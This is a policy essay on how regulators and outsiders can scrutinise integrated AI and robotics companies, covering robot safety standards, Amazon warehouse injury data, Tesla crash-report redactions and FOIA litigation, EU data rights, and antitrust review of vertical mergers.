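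Johnson's finding may not apply to an integrated developer. Johnson measured the effect on neighbouring employers, and a huge chip factory in rural Texas may not have any in its industry. A press release also works only if people can understand the violation. "Company removed the guard from a press" will worry workers at the next plant more than a dispute over whether a model update required a new risk assessment.

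### When the maker, installer and employer are the same company

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot's maker and another for the integrator, the company that installs the robot in a production line and adds grippers, fences and sensors. The International Organization for Standardization published the third edition of the first part in February 2025 (ISO 2025). The revised standard has new robot classifications and clearer guidelines for makers and integrators, according to The Robot Report. The standard is voluntary in the United States, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

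OSHA's manual also recommends that the employer write the safety standard into the contract with the integrator and check the finished installation before anyone starts it up. The manual warns that "it is not enough to simply trust the integrator". The maker should design out as many dangers as possible, the integrator should guard against the rest, and the employer should train the workers and keep the safeguards working.

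One company can do all of this. The manual says that some employers integrate their own robots and should then meet the integrator's requirements as well. The duties remain, but there is no separate customer who can refuse to accept or pay for an unsafe installation. An internal safety team can do the same tests, perhaps with better access to the designs, but its boss may also be in charge of getting the production line running.

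Frequent updates make this harder. The manual calls for a separate risk assessment for each robot application, even when the machines are identical, because one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. It also says to review the assessment after any change. If every update counted as a change, a company with 1,000 robot stations and weekly updates would have to do 52,000 reviews a year. The company would argue that an update doesn't change the application as long as the speed, force and space limits stay the same. That is sensible if the limits are independent of the model, but the company itself judges whether they are.

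The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with some of these problems more directly. It treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer, so a developer can't avoid the rules by keeping its robots rather than selling them. It exempts research machines in temporary laboratory use, but a working production line would have trouble qualifying. The manufacturer must prepare technical documents and declare that the machine is safe. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they give reasons, and the machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A German inspector could therefore find out when the developer changed the safety software.

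For most machines, the EU lets manufacturers certify their own compliance with the rules. But an outside testing body must get involved when a safety function uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour. A robot will probably need an outside check if a learning system decides when it has come too close to a person, but probably not if a conventional controller enforces the safe distance and the AI only plans the movements. The rule gives developers a good reason to keep the AI away from safety functions, which is likely to make robots safer but also means that outside testers will learn less about the model.

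The regulation requires a new safety assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be a software update. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it calls for significant new protection. A developer that plans weekly updates from the start could therefore argue that none of them is substantial. A modern factory would be hard to run if every small update needed a full assessment, but a broad enough update plan could cover almost any change. Regulators will have to decide how specific such plans must be, and may get a chance when the European Commission adds the AI requirements due by August 2028.

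### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

As a last resort, the controller of a conventional robot arm stops the arm and cuts the power. A humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, so the same emergency stop could drop it onto someone nearby. Most robot standards assume that the machine is fixed in place or can stand without active balancing, according to a study of humanoid standards by IEEE (2025), an engineering association.

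ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels, in workplaces closed to the public. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national members send comments. Novanta, a supplier that participates in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. ISO plans to cover installation later, in a second part.

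Until then, OSHA can still regulate humanoids under the general duty clause, and companies can borrow from existing standards. But inspectors won't have an agreed rule for how far a worker should stand from a robot that may fall, or how gently the robot has to fall. Companies that build and use their own humanoids will settle these questions first, and their engineers may well write the standard, since they have most of the experience.

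### What injury records revealed about Amazon

Amazon is the best test of whether outsiders can check an integrated robot maker, because it both makes and uses its warehouse robots. Outsiders can check a surprising amount, because large US employers in many industries must report worker injuries to OSHA each year, and OSHA publishes the figures for each site.

In *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023), the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, used these records to compare Amazon's warehouses without needing the company's permission. Of all Amazon's fulfilment centres in the country, the one in Schodack, New York, had the highest rate of injuries requiring time off or a job transfer in 2021, at 19.8 per 100 full-time workers. The next year, during an OSHA investigation, the rate fell only to 17.9.

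Researchers have also used injury data to study whether robots make warehouses safer. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries at warehouses with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. They examined more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They used triple differences, a method that compares how gaps between groups change, so that permanent differences between warehouses don't distort the result. This method can't rule out every other explanation, but it is much more convincing than comparing average injury rates.

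Severe injuries here are those that keep someone off work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains and strains that lead to lighter duties but not time off. Robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, while the remaining workers repeat the same movements faster. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes online posts in which some workers reported having to pick items two to three times as fast as at traditional warehouses. The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day, which supports the view that speed was at least partly to blame.

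Earlier reports seemed to show the opposite for serious injuries. The investigative newsroom Reveal found a rate 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, as Engadget reported, and a union coalition put the difference at 54% for 2019, according to OnLabor. Much of the conflict probably arises because Reveal and the coalition counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues counted them as non-severe. Amazon has also argued that its rates looked high because it recorded even minor injuries. If so, a company that keeps honest records can look worse than its competitors, which is a weakness of any system that relies on employers' own reports.

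OSHA itself has been less effective here than its data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Worker Safety and Health* that OSHA rarely identifies and addresses ergonomic hazards, such as repeated bending and reaching, at warehouse and delivery companies. But in December 2024, after inspections at ten sites, OSHA reached an ergonomics settlement with Amazon that covered all the company's US warehouses. Amazon paid only $145,000, but the settlement's scope was more important. OSHA could not have covered all those warehouses with a single agreement if hundreds of separate companies had owned them.

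Outsiders can still learn very little about the AI from these records. Researchers could find out which warehouses had robots, but the yearly totals don't show which version of DeepFleet, Amazon's routing model, was running when someone got hurt. If an update in March made the work too fast and another in May slowed it down again, researchers couldn't separate their effects in the annual total.

### Boeing, Figure and the people who check their own employer

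Regulators often let a company check its own products because they lack the staff or expertise to do it themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. This arrangement has existed in various forms for decades, during which flying became extremely safe, but it failed with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

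The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. Some of the FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't learn about the wider use, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them, although a jury acquitted the one who stood trial. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and bad readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

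The employees who approved Boeing's work on behalf of the FAA were paid by Boeing, which also made decisions about their careers. In a 2016 company survey that a House of Representatives committee later obtained, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

As with the 737 MAX, the original safety analysis of an AI-run factory matters much less if the company changes the software afterwards and the regulator doesn't hear about it. But the FAA had more power over Boeing than OSHA has over a robot maker. An aircraft needs approval before it can carry passengers, and the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country, as it did in March 2019 after other regulators had acted. A US company can put a robot of its own design to work without any federal approval, and OSHA can't recall a robot model.

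When no regulator has to approve a robot, much depends on the company's own safety staff. Figure AI, a California start-up, builds humanoid robots and trains the models that control them. In September 2025 it fired Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety. Gruendel sued in federal court on 21 November, alleging that the dismissal was retaliation for safety warnings, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

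Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. His complaint also says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The case does not appear to have reached a judgment, so either account could be wrong.

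Many industrial arms could break a skull, so companies put them behind fences. Whether Figure's robot was unsafe therefore depends on whether the company planned to let people work close to it, and on what would have kept the force down. An outside tester could answer this with a force sensor in an afternoon. Instead, the public learned of the tests only because the head of the safety programme lost their job and went to court.

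Workers who face retaliation for reporting dangers can complain to OSHA, but federal law gives them only 30 days to file, and only the Labor Department can then sue on their behalf. State law can offer more protection. A safety engineer at an integrated company still has fewer outsiders to turn to than one at an independent robot maker, whose customers may want to see test results before they buy.

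### Hazards that spread across plants

Safety regulators are most effective against dangers that stay in one place, such as a missing machine guard, a blocked fire exit or a leaking gas cylinder. An inspector can see the problem, order the company to fix it and come back to check, and it makes little difference whether the factory belongs to an AI developer.

A fault in a shared model can cause injuries at many plants that each look like a local accident. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 robots in 20 plants, and an update causes them to miscalculate the position of a kneeling person. One technician is hurt in Ohio, another in Nevada and a third in Germany. An inspector may reasonably conclude in each case that the technician stood in the wrong place. The developer has the data from all 20 plants and could notice the pattern within days. OSHA's injury forms have no field for the model version,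 so the agency could discover the connection only by looking for it in written descriptions. US regulators do collect crash reports on automated vehicles nationally, which makes it easier to spot a fault across a fleet.

The developer can also correct all 10,000 robots overnight, much faster than 20 independent factories could each install a repair. But it could remove the evidence just as quickly, before anyone outside has seen it. The EU's log of software versions would help in Germany, but only if the fault was in safety software. A US inspector would first need a reason to suspect the update, and would then have to ask for the developer's own records.

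Workplace inspectors also have no general authority to ask what a factory is for. If a plant started making parts for attack drones instead of delivery drones, an inspector would check the same guards, exits and gas alarms. The plant could pass every inspection without the inspector recording who had ordered the parts.

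## Who gets the data when one company makes the machine, runs it and trains its model?

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes that involve driving software, which gives road-safety regulators something close to a national record of which model was running at the time. Workplace inspectors have no such record for injuries caused by robots, so cars are the best place to find out who sees the data after an accident.

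After a crash, police can ask a human driver what they saw and why they didn't brake. If software was driving, investigators need its log to answer those questions. The log may contain the camera images, the objects the model identified, the commands it issued, and the time a human took over. A dented fence won't show whether the model failed to detect the fence or misidentified it. If one company made the machine, ran it and trained the model, that company may have the only copy of the log.

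Tesla builds cars, trains the models that drive them, and has run its own robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, though it is not a frontier developer. It also sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise. Tesla's software therefore runs both in customers' cars and in a fleet Tesla operates, so we can compare what outsiders learn about each.

### What companies have to report

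Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report crashes under an order described in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. For driver-assistance systems, a company must report a crash if the system was on within the 30 seconds before impact and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA also required a report whenever the car needed towing until 2025, when it dropped that rule for driver assistance, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. The towing rule still applies to vehicles that drive themselves.

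These reports can lead to investigations. In October 2024 they prompted NHTSA to examine whether FSD failed to detect when poor visibility was impairing it and failed to warn the driver. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to its next stage and expanded it from 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA could spot the pattern because reports from across the country go to one office.

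But NHTSA depends on the company to notice a crash and report it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 Tesla reports that the agency suspected were late, some about crashes several months old. Tesla had to report a crash within one day or five days of learning about it, depending on the type. NHTSA also had information that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company may never have reported. The agency warned that failing to answer its questions fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers confidential.

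The delays don't prove bad faith. NHTSA asked whether faulty communication parts in the cars had kept Tesla from learning about some of the crashes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla's automated system receives nothing, and that this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. If so, the worst crashes may be among the hardest for Tesla to detect.

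Near misses don't count as crashes, so companies don't have to report them. According to the senators, former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars told Reuters that they had seen cars nearly hit children. The public heard about those clips only because the workers talked to a reporter.

A company can also leave the most important part of an accident out of its report. In October 2023 another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had video of the dragging but didn't mention it in its first reports to NHTSA, which initially had only the company's written account. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

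### Telling the regulator and telling the public

NHTSA receives the full reports and publishes a redacted copy every month. A company can ask it to withhold three fields from the public as confidential business information. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, these are the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions its software is meant to handle. Outsiders would need those three fields more than any others to judge the software.

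Tesla removes all three from nearly every driver-assistance report. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla blacks out the description in 99.9% of them, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla also files about 85% of all such reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so its redactions determine most of what the public can read. Lambert acknowledges that the high count doesn't necessarily mean Tesla's software is worse, because its customers probably drive more miles with these systems than anyone else's.

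NHTSA can read the full reports, keep them confidential, investigate and order recalls. But when the public can't read the crash descriptions, nobody else can check whether the agency has missed or ignored a pattern. Researchers can't compare similar crashes, and the family of someone who died can't learn from the public file what the car did.

In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s, one in Florida and one in Arizona, stopped in live freeway lanes, and other vehicles hit them and killed the drivers. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged in both cars, but Tesla redacted the explanation. The software might have braked for no reason, or it might have stopped because the driver had become unresponsive, and outsiders can't tell which from the public versions of the reports.

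We know which crashes these were only because Lambert's publication, Electrek, matched the redacted reports to local news. The reports still show the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash, so a journalist can compare them with police statements. This works because a fatal crash on a public road brings police and often reporters, but it would rarely work for a robot accident inside a factory. OSHA publishes injury totals for each site, but as the Amazon studies showed, those don't identify the software.

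### What the 17 robotaxi reports contained

Tesla's robotaxi crash reports were just as opaque for most of a year. Tesla redacted its account of every crash, while Waymo, Zoox and the other robotaxi operators published detailed accounts of theirs. In May 2026 Tesla refiled the reports without redactions, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduced all 17 accounts, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026.

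Most of the 17 crashes were minor, and Tesla's software was probably not to blame for more than half of them. In seven, another road user ran into a robotaxi that was stopped or moving forward at 2 mph. In another, a car reversed into the robotaxi's path, and in another, a dog ran out in front of it. One robotaxi hit a curb after a puncture. The software seems more likely to be at fault in the other five crashes that happened while it was driving, when robotaxis hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. Only two crashes injured anyone, both slightly, although one of the injured people went to hospital.

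Remote operators, not the software, were driving in the last two crashes. Each time, the robotaxi had stopped and the safety monitor on board had asked for help, so an operator took control. One drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. At other robotaxi companies, remote staff typically advise the software and don't drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Outsiders had no way of finding out that human backup had caused these two crashes, so they could have mistaken them for software failures or assumed that the backup made the robotaxis safer.

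So secrecy had hurt Tesla as well as the public. When critics had only a crash count, they could assume the worst, but the accounts Tesla later released mostly support the company. Tesla wrote those accounts, though, and the public still can't check them against the logs. The release covered only the robotaxis, and in September 2026 Tesla was still redacting its driver-assistance reports, which are far more numerous and include deaths.

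### The Cybercab's confidential answers

In September 2026 Tesla launched the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the rules, and the government doesn't approve the cars before sale. One federal rule requires a foot control for the brakes, so outsiders had reason to ask how Tesla had certified the Cybercab.

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions and required answers under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered, but the public version of its reply is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). Tesla had done much the same in 2025, when NHTSA asked about the new robotaxi service and published no version of the reply (Bloomberg Law, *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride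 in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month*, 2025).

NHTSA can still read the answers and act on them, and some may contain real engineering secrets. It is less plausible that every sentence does, including the explanation of how a car without pedals complies with a rule about pedals.

Anyone can buy a self-certified product and test it, which is a practical safeguard. NHTSA itself buys cars from dealers to check that they comply. If a company kept all its robotaxis or factory robots for its own use, nobody outside could buy one to test, and the written answers would matter much more.

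Requiring approval before sale doesn't guarantee openness either. According to Popa, the Dutch vehicle regulator approved the supervised version of FSD in April 2026, then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Tesla had to convince Dutch officials before it could sell the system, a significant difference from the US approach, but outsiders still don't know what convinced them.

### When is a crash report a business secret?

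The Washington Post sued over NHTSA's redactions in May 2024. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

For decades, courts usually asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about stores' food-stamp sales. The Court held that information is confidential at least when the company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Since 2016, an agency that uses this kind of exemption has generally also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from the release.

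On 25 March 2026 a federal judge in Washington decided most of the Post's case, ruling that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's crash descriptions and hardware and software versions because Tesla kept them private and disclosure would harm it competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The Post argued that drivers can already see some of the data on their phones or the car's screen, but the judge said that seeing individual data points about one's own car is different from having the combined data for the whole fleet.

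NHTSA lost on other points. It had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information, because the test depends on how each company treats its own information, not on what is normal in the industry. It also had not shown that releasing Tesla's data on operating conditions would cause foreseeable harm. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge did not order NHTSA to publish that data because the facts about harm were still in dispute. The judge also wanted more information about privacy before deciding on exact crash locations. With those questions open, an appeal would normally have to wait for a final judgment.

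The ruling seems a fair application of the 2019 test, but the test favors secretive companies. Tesla can claim that it customarily keeps crash descriptions private because it has always redacted them, while Waymo can hardly claim this because it publishes its own. The judge also treated NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's requests for secrecy as a reason to keep the data secret now, since Tesla had come to rely on it.

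An integrated developer would be in a strong position under this test. If it keeps its robots rather than selling them, it may never have shown their performance data to anyone, and could truthfully say that it had always kept the data private. A company that sells robots has to share some of this data with customers, who may talk about it unless their contracts forbid this.

Even so, Tesla chose to publish its robotaxi crash descriptions about two months after winning the right to secrecy. The exemption allows the government to withhold information, but a regulator can make disclosure a condition of operating. For example, NHTSA could stop accepting confidentiality claims for crash descriptions in future reports, although Tesla might challenge that in court.

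### The data Tesla said it couldn't find

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other without using the Freedom of Information Act. That evidence can include trade secrets, usually under an order not to share them. But this works only if the other side finds the evidence and hands it over.

In 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. When Angulo and Benavides's family sued, Tesla said it could not find key data about the crash. Their lawyers took a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart. The hacker found the data in a few minutes, according to FlowingData's *Hacker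 accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. The hacker told The Washington Post (in an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review) that the computer had clearly kept the data.

Tesla later acknowledged it had the data after all, but denied hiding it on purpose. In August 2025 the jury found the driver mostly responsible and Tesla one third responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. We can't tell how much the missing data influenced the jury, which also heard a great deal about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

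The plaintiffs could get the data without Tesla's cooperation because the car contained its own copy, and Tesla didn't own the car. If one of Tesla's robotaxis had crashed, the wreck would have belonged to Tesla. Police could still seize it as evidence, and a court could order Tesla to preserve it, but someone would have to act before the company repaired or scrapped it. A developer could repair or scrap a robot arm in its own factory the same afternoon. An independent recorder that the company couldn't erase would help preserve the data.

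### Why owners' rights don't help much

Another way to open up a machine's data is to give the machine's owners or users rights to that data. In the United States, farmers have fought hardest for this. When a sensor in a modern tractor detects a fault, the software may slow or stop the tractor until someone clears the error code. Deere, the largest US maker of farm machinery, long gave its full diagnostic software only to authorised dealers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere, alleging that this restriction let it monopolise repairs and charge more for them. Deere denies breaking the law. Later that year it began selling farmers a more capable repair tool.

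Farmers wanted to bring in the harvest without waiting for a dealer, not to oversee AI. But thousands of owners with money at stake tend to be persistent investigators, and a farmer or independent mechanic who can read the fault codes can also notice when the same fault keeps coming back after an update.

The EU has made this kind of access a general right. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected machine has free access to the data it generates and can have that data sent to someone else, such as an independent repairer. A user can be someone who owns, rents or leases the machine. Products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make the data easy to access.

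Suppose an independent German factory rents robots from an AI developer and one of them hits a worker. The factory could demand the sensor readings and pass them to an outside engineer. Its right covers raw data and the information needed to interpret it, but generally not the conclusions a proprietary algorithm draws from that data. The engineer might learn that something was 40 centimetres from the arm, but not whether the model had recognised it as a person. The developer can also refuse to share data in exceptional cases if revealing trade secrets would probably cause it serious economic damage.

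If the developer owns the factory, it is the user under the Data Act and would have to request the data from itself. It might not even have that right, because the Act covers connected products placed on the EU market, and the developer could argue that a robot it built and kept was never placed on the market. Public authorities can use the Act to demand data only in exceptional situations, such as emergencies, so it doesn't give them routine access either.

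American law has the same weakness. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in a car's event data recorder, which stores the last seconds before a crash, belongs to the car's owner or lessee. The law stops others from reading the data without the owner's or lessee's consent. This protects ordinary drivers, but it protects the company when the car is part of its own robotaxi fleet.

Repair rights similarly depend on a machine's owner being separate from its manufacturer. If Deere ran its own farms, its mechanics would have every tool they needed, and there would be no independent farmers to complain about lacking those tools.

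Rights held by the people a machine records or affects are more useful, because they don't depend on who owns the machine. EU data-protection law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court used this law to order Uber to give drivers information about automated decisions that affected them. A worker in a developer's German plant could similarly request footage of their own accident. But they would get only data about themselves, not the records of the other 500 robots running the same model, and the company could object that the footage also shows their colleagues.

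### The case for secrecy

Tesla's main argument is that crash data would help its competitors. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which covers data on 22 crashes, said that releasing the data would reveal what Tesla's software can do, which data its cars record, and how the company investigates accidents. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* reports that, in the Post's case, Tesla argued that rivals would normally have to spend a lot of money to learn what Tesla had learned.

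This is a good argument for keeping some of the data secret. If a competitor had thousands of crash reports labelled by software version, it could see which updates solved which problems. Full sensor logs would reveal even more. Other carmakers also ask for secrecy in investigations, as Ford did when it asked NHTSA to protect information about its internal processes. But a paragraph saying that a car reversed into a pole reveals little, and Waymo has published such paragraphs for years while running a much larger robotaxi service than Tesla's. If disclosing them caused serious competitive harm, we would expect to see some sign of it at Waymo.

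Privacy is a reason to remove names and perhaps exact addresses. The judge in the Post's case thought the privacy interest in crash locations was small, since the spreadsheet doesn't identify anyone by itself. That may understate the risk a little, because Electrek needed only the city and time to connect reports to named people who had died. But those names were already in the news, and the risk doesn't justify hiding what the software did.

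Security is a stronger concern in factories than on roads. Logs from a chip plant could include camera footage of secret equipment, and attackers could use a public list of software versions to find robots with a flaw the company had not yet fixed. A regulator can deal with this by receiving the full log in confidence and publishing a description after the company has fixed the flaw.

Companies also worry that people will make misleading comparisons. Tesla's cars transmit data automatically, so Tesla may learn about crashes that a company with less connected cars would miss. A raw count would then make the company with better monitoring look less safe. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its data alone.

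But that is a reason to publish more data, starting with the mileage. Tesla also promotes FSD with its own comparisons. According to the senators' letter, it compared crashes in which Tesla airbags went off with a broader federal category of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system had been on within five seconds of impact, not the 30 seconds NHTSA uses. Each of these choices would tend to make FSD look safer. FSD may still be safer than human drivers, but the public can't check while Tesla withholds much of the evidence.

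## Can antitrust law keep integrated AI companies open to outside scrutiny?

When a developer buys a robot maker or a chip supplier, antitrust officials can demand internal documents that other outsiders might never see. They review the deal for harm to competition, not for AI safety, but their work can still help outside overseers. If they block the merger, the companies stay separate and keep contracts and invoices for their dealings with each other. Officials also learn how the companies work together by investigating a merger, even if they don't block it.

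A vertical merger joins a supplier with its customer, so the number of competitors at each stage doesn't change. The main worry is foreclosure, in which the integrated company refuses to supply rivals, or offers them worse terms, to help its own downstream business.

### When does it pay to refuse a rival?

US officials judge this risk under *Guideline 5* of the merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept them in 2025. Officials look at whether the merged company could limit its rivals' access to something they need, and whether it would gain by doing so.

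Suppose a developer that builds humanoid robots buys the company that makes the best robot joints, which rival robot makers also use. How much the developer could hurt these rivals depends on how good the alternative joints are and how much the joints matter to a robot. It could keep selling to them but deliver late, hold back new features or make the joints harder to connect to other companies' software, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from ordinary bad service.

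Whether the developer would gain is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let m_U be the margin it loses on each input it doesn't sell, m_D the margin it earns on each finished product, and d the share of its rivals' lost sales that it captures. If rivals lose one sale for every input they can't buy, refusal pays when

d × m_D > m_U.

Suppose the developer makes a profit of $2,000 on each set of joints and $8,000 on each finished robot, counting its own joints at what they cost to produce. Refusing to sell 1,000 sets costs it $2 million. It needs 250 extra robot sales to earn that back, so refusal is profitable when d exceeds 25%. If d is 40%, the developer gains $1.2 million, and if d is 10%, it loses $1.2 million. Before the merger, the joint maker had no such motive because it sold no robots.

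The result changes a lot if rivals have alternatives. If they could find other joints for half their robots, they would lose only 500 sales, and the developer would have to capture more than half of those.

The same reasoning helps to explain why SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic, its competitor. At the full rate, one month's rent is more than a quarter's sales for the unit that includes Grok, so Grok would have to win a very large amount of business from Anthropic to make up for the lost rent. If Grok's sales grew, or if other customers wanted the computers, SpaceX could have less reason to rent them to Anthropic.

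Officials can't observe d before a merger, so they estimate it from evidence about how closely the companies compete and from the companies' own planning documents, which the Justice Department considers "highly probative". The department gives little credit to a promise to keep supplying rivals if the company would profit from breaking it.

The department also worries about what a supplier learns from its customers' orders. A robot maker that orders 5,000 sets of joints from the developer for next spring reveals roughly how many robots it plans to build. The robot maker might switch to a worse supplier to keep that private. That would harm competition and leave the developer with fewer customers who test its parts and can complain about them.

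### The case for letting a company own its supplier

Vertical mergers can also lower prices. Suppose a robot's joints cost $6,000 to make and sell for $8,000, and the rest of the robot costs $12,000. An independent robot maker spends $20,000 on each robot, so it turns down a customer who offers $19,000. A company that also made the joints would spend $18,000 and could accept. Economists call this eliminating double marginalisation, because the merged company adds one margin to the price instead of two.

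But the integrated company won't always want that order. If the customer was about to buy a rival's robot that uses the same joints, the company would make $1,000 on its own robot but lose the $2,000 margin on the joints it would have sold to the rival. Officials therefore check whether the merged company would cut its prices, and whether a better contract could achieve the same cut without a merger.

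The other main benefit is coordination, since engineers can change the joint and the robot together. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of this for AI. In its model, a developer licenses its AI to a separate company, the deployer, which puts effort into adapting it for users. A rival developer enters in the second of two periods. Experience with the first developer's AI makes it easier for the deployer to keep adapting that AI, and a number k measures how strong this learning is.

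If the developer and the deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears. The deployer then keeps all the revenue from each unit of use, θ, and its effort in the first period is

Q₁ = (1 + η)θ / 2c.

Here c is the basic cost of effort, and η measures how much the developer's published tools and information make adaptation easier. With Xu and colleagues' illustrative values (θ = 5, c = 1, η = 1.5), effort is 6.25. A separate deployer with the same tools that paid a fee of 2.5 per unit would put in half as much. In the second period, the merged company's effort rises by a further factor of 1 + kQ₁ because it has learned from the first period.

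The disadvantage is that the merged company keeps using its own AI even when the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that integration raises the two companies' joint profit, consumer benefit and total welfare when learning is strong enough, but can lower all three when learning is weak. Letting the merged company use the rival's AI for some of its work reduces any loss.

Learning may well be strong in a factory, where engineers get to know how one model behaves on their machines. That is a guess, because Xu and colleagues suggest a way to measure k but don't estimate it for any industry. Their welfare measure adds up profits and consumer benefits but leaves out accidents and oversight, so a merger could score well on it and still make the company harder to check.

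### How often do officials win?

US officials have had trouble stopping vertical mergers in court. In *Vertical Merger Enforcement in the Draft Merger Guidelines*, Salop and Sturiale (2023) describe a run of lost trials in which judges rejected the government's evidence that the merged company would have the ability and incentive to foreclose rivals. When AT&T bought the media company Time Warner in 2018, for example, the judge accepted that the merger would not meaningfully increase the incentive to foreclose.

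The FTC did better against Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines and had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests that depend on them. In December 2023 an appeals court accepted most of the FTC's reasoning on foreclosure but sent the case back over a legal error. Illumina then agreed to give up Grail. But Illumina dominated its market, and few of the suppliers that AI developers have bought dominate theirs. According to JD Supra's *What Do the Guidelines Say?*, officials have rarely challenged vertical mergers unless the companies had large market shares at both stages, often above 50%. A developer that buys a small robot maker or a builder of power plants will usually fall far below that, so antitrust law is unlikely to keep the two companies apart.

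### What officials can learn without winning

Antitrust officials can learn a lot from reviewing a merger, even if they never challenge it. Companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before most US deals worth more than $133.9 million, then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials are concerned, they can issue a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data that often takes companies months to answer.

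In 2025 the FTC introduced a longer merger notification form. According to Mondaq, it required companies to explain their reasons for a deal, describe the supply relationships between them and identify certain overlapping officers and directors. Those questions would have suited a vertical merger between companies with the same chief executive. But business groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the form in February 2026. On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal, as Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *What's Old Is New Again*.

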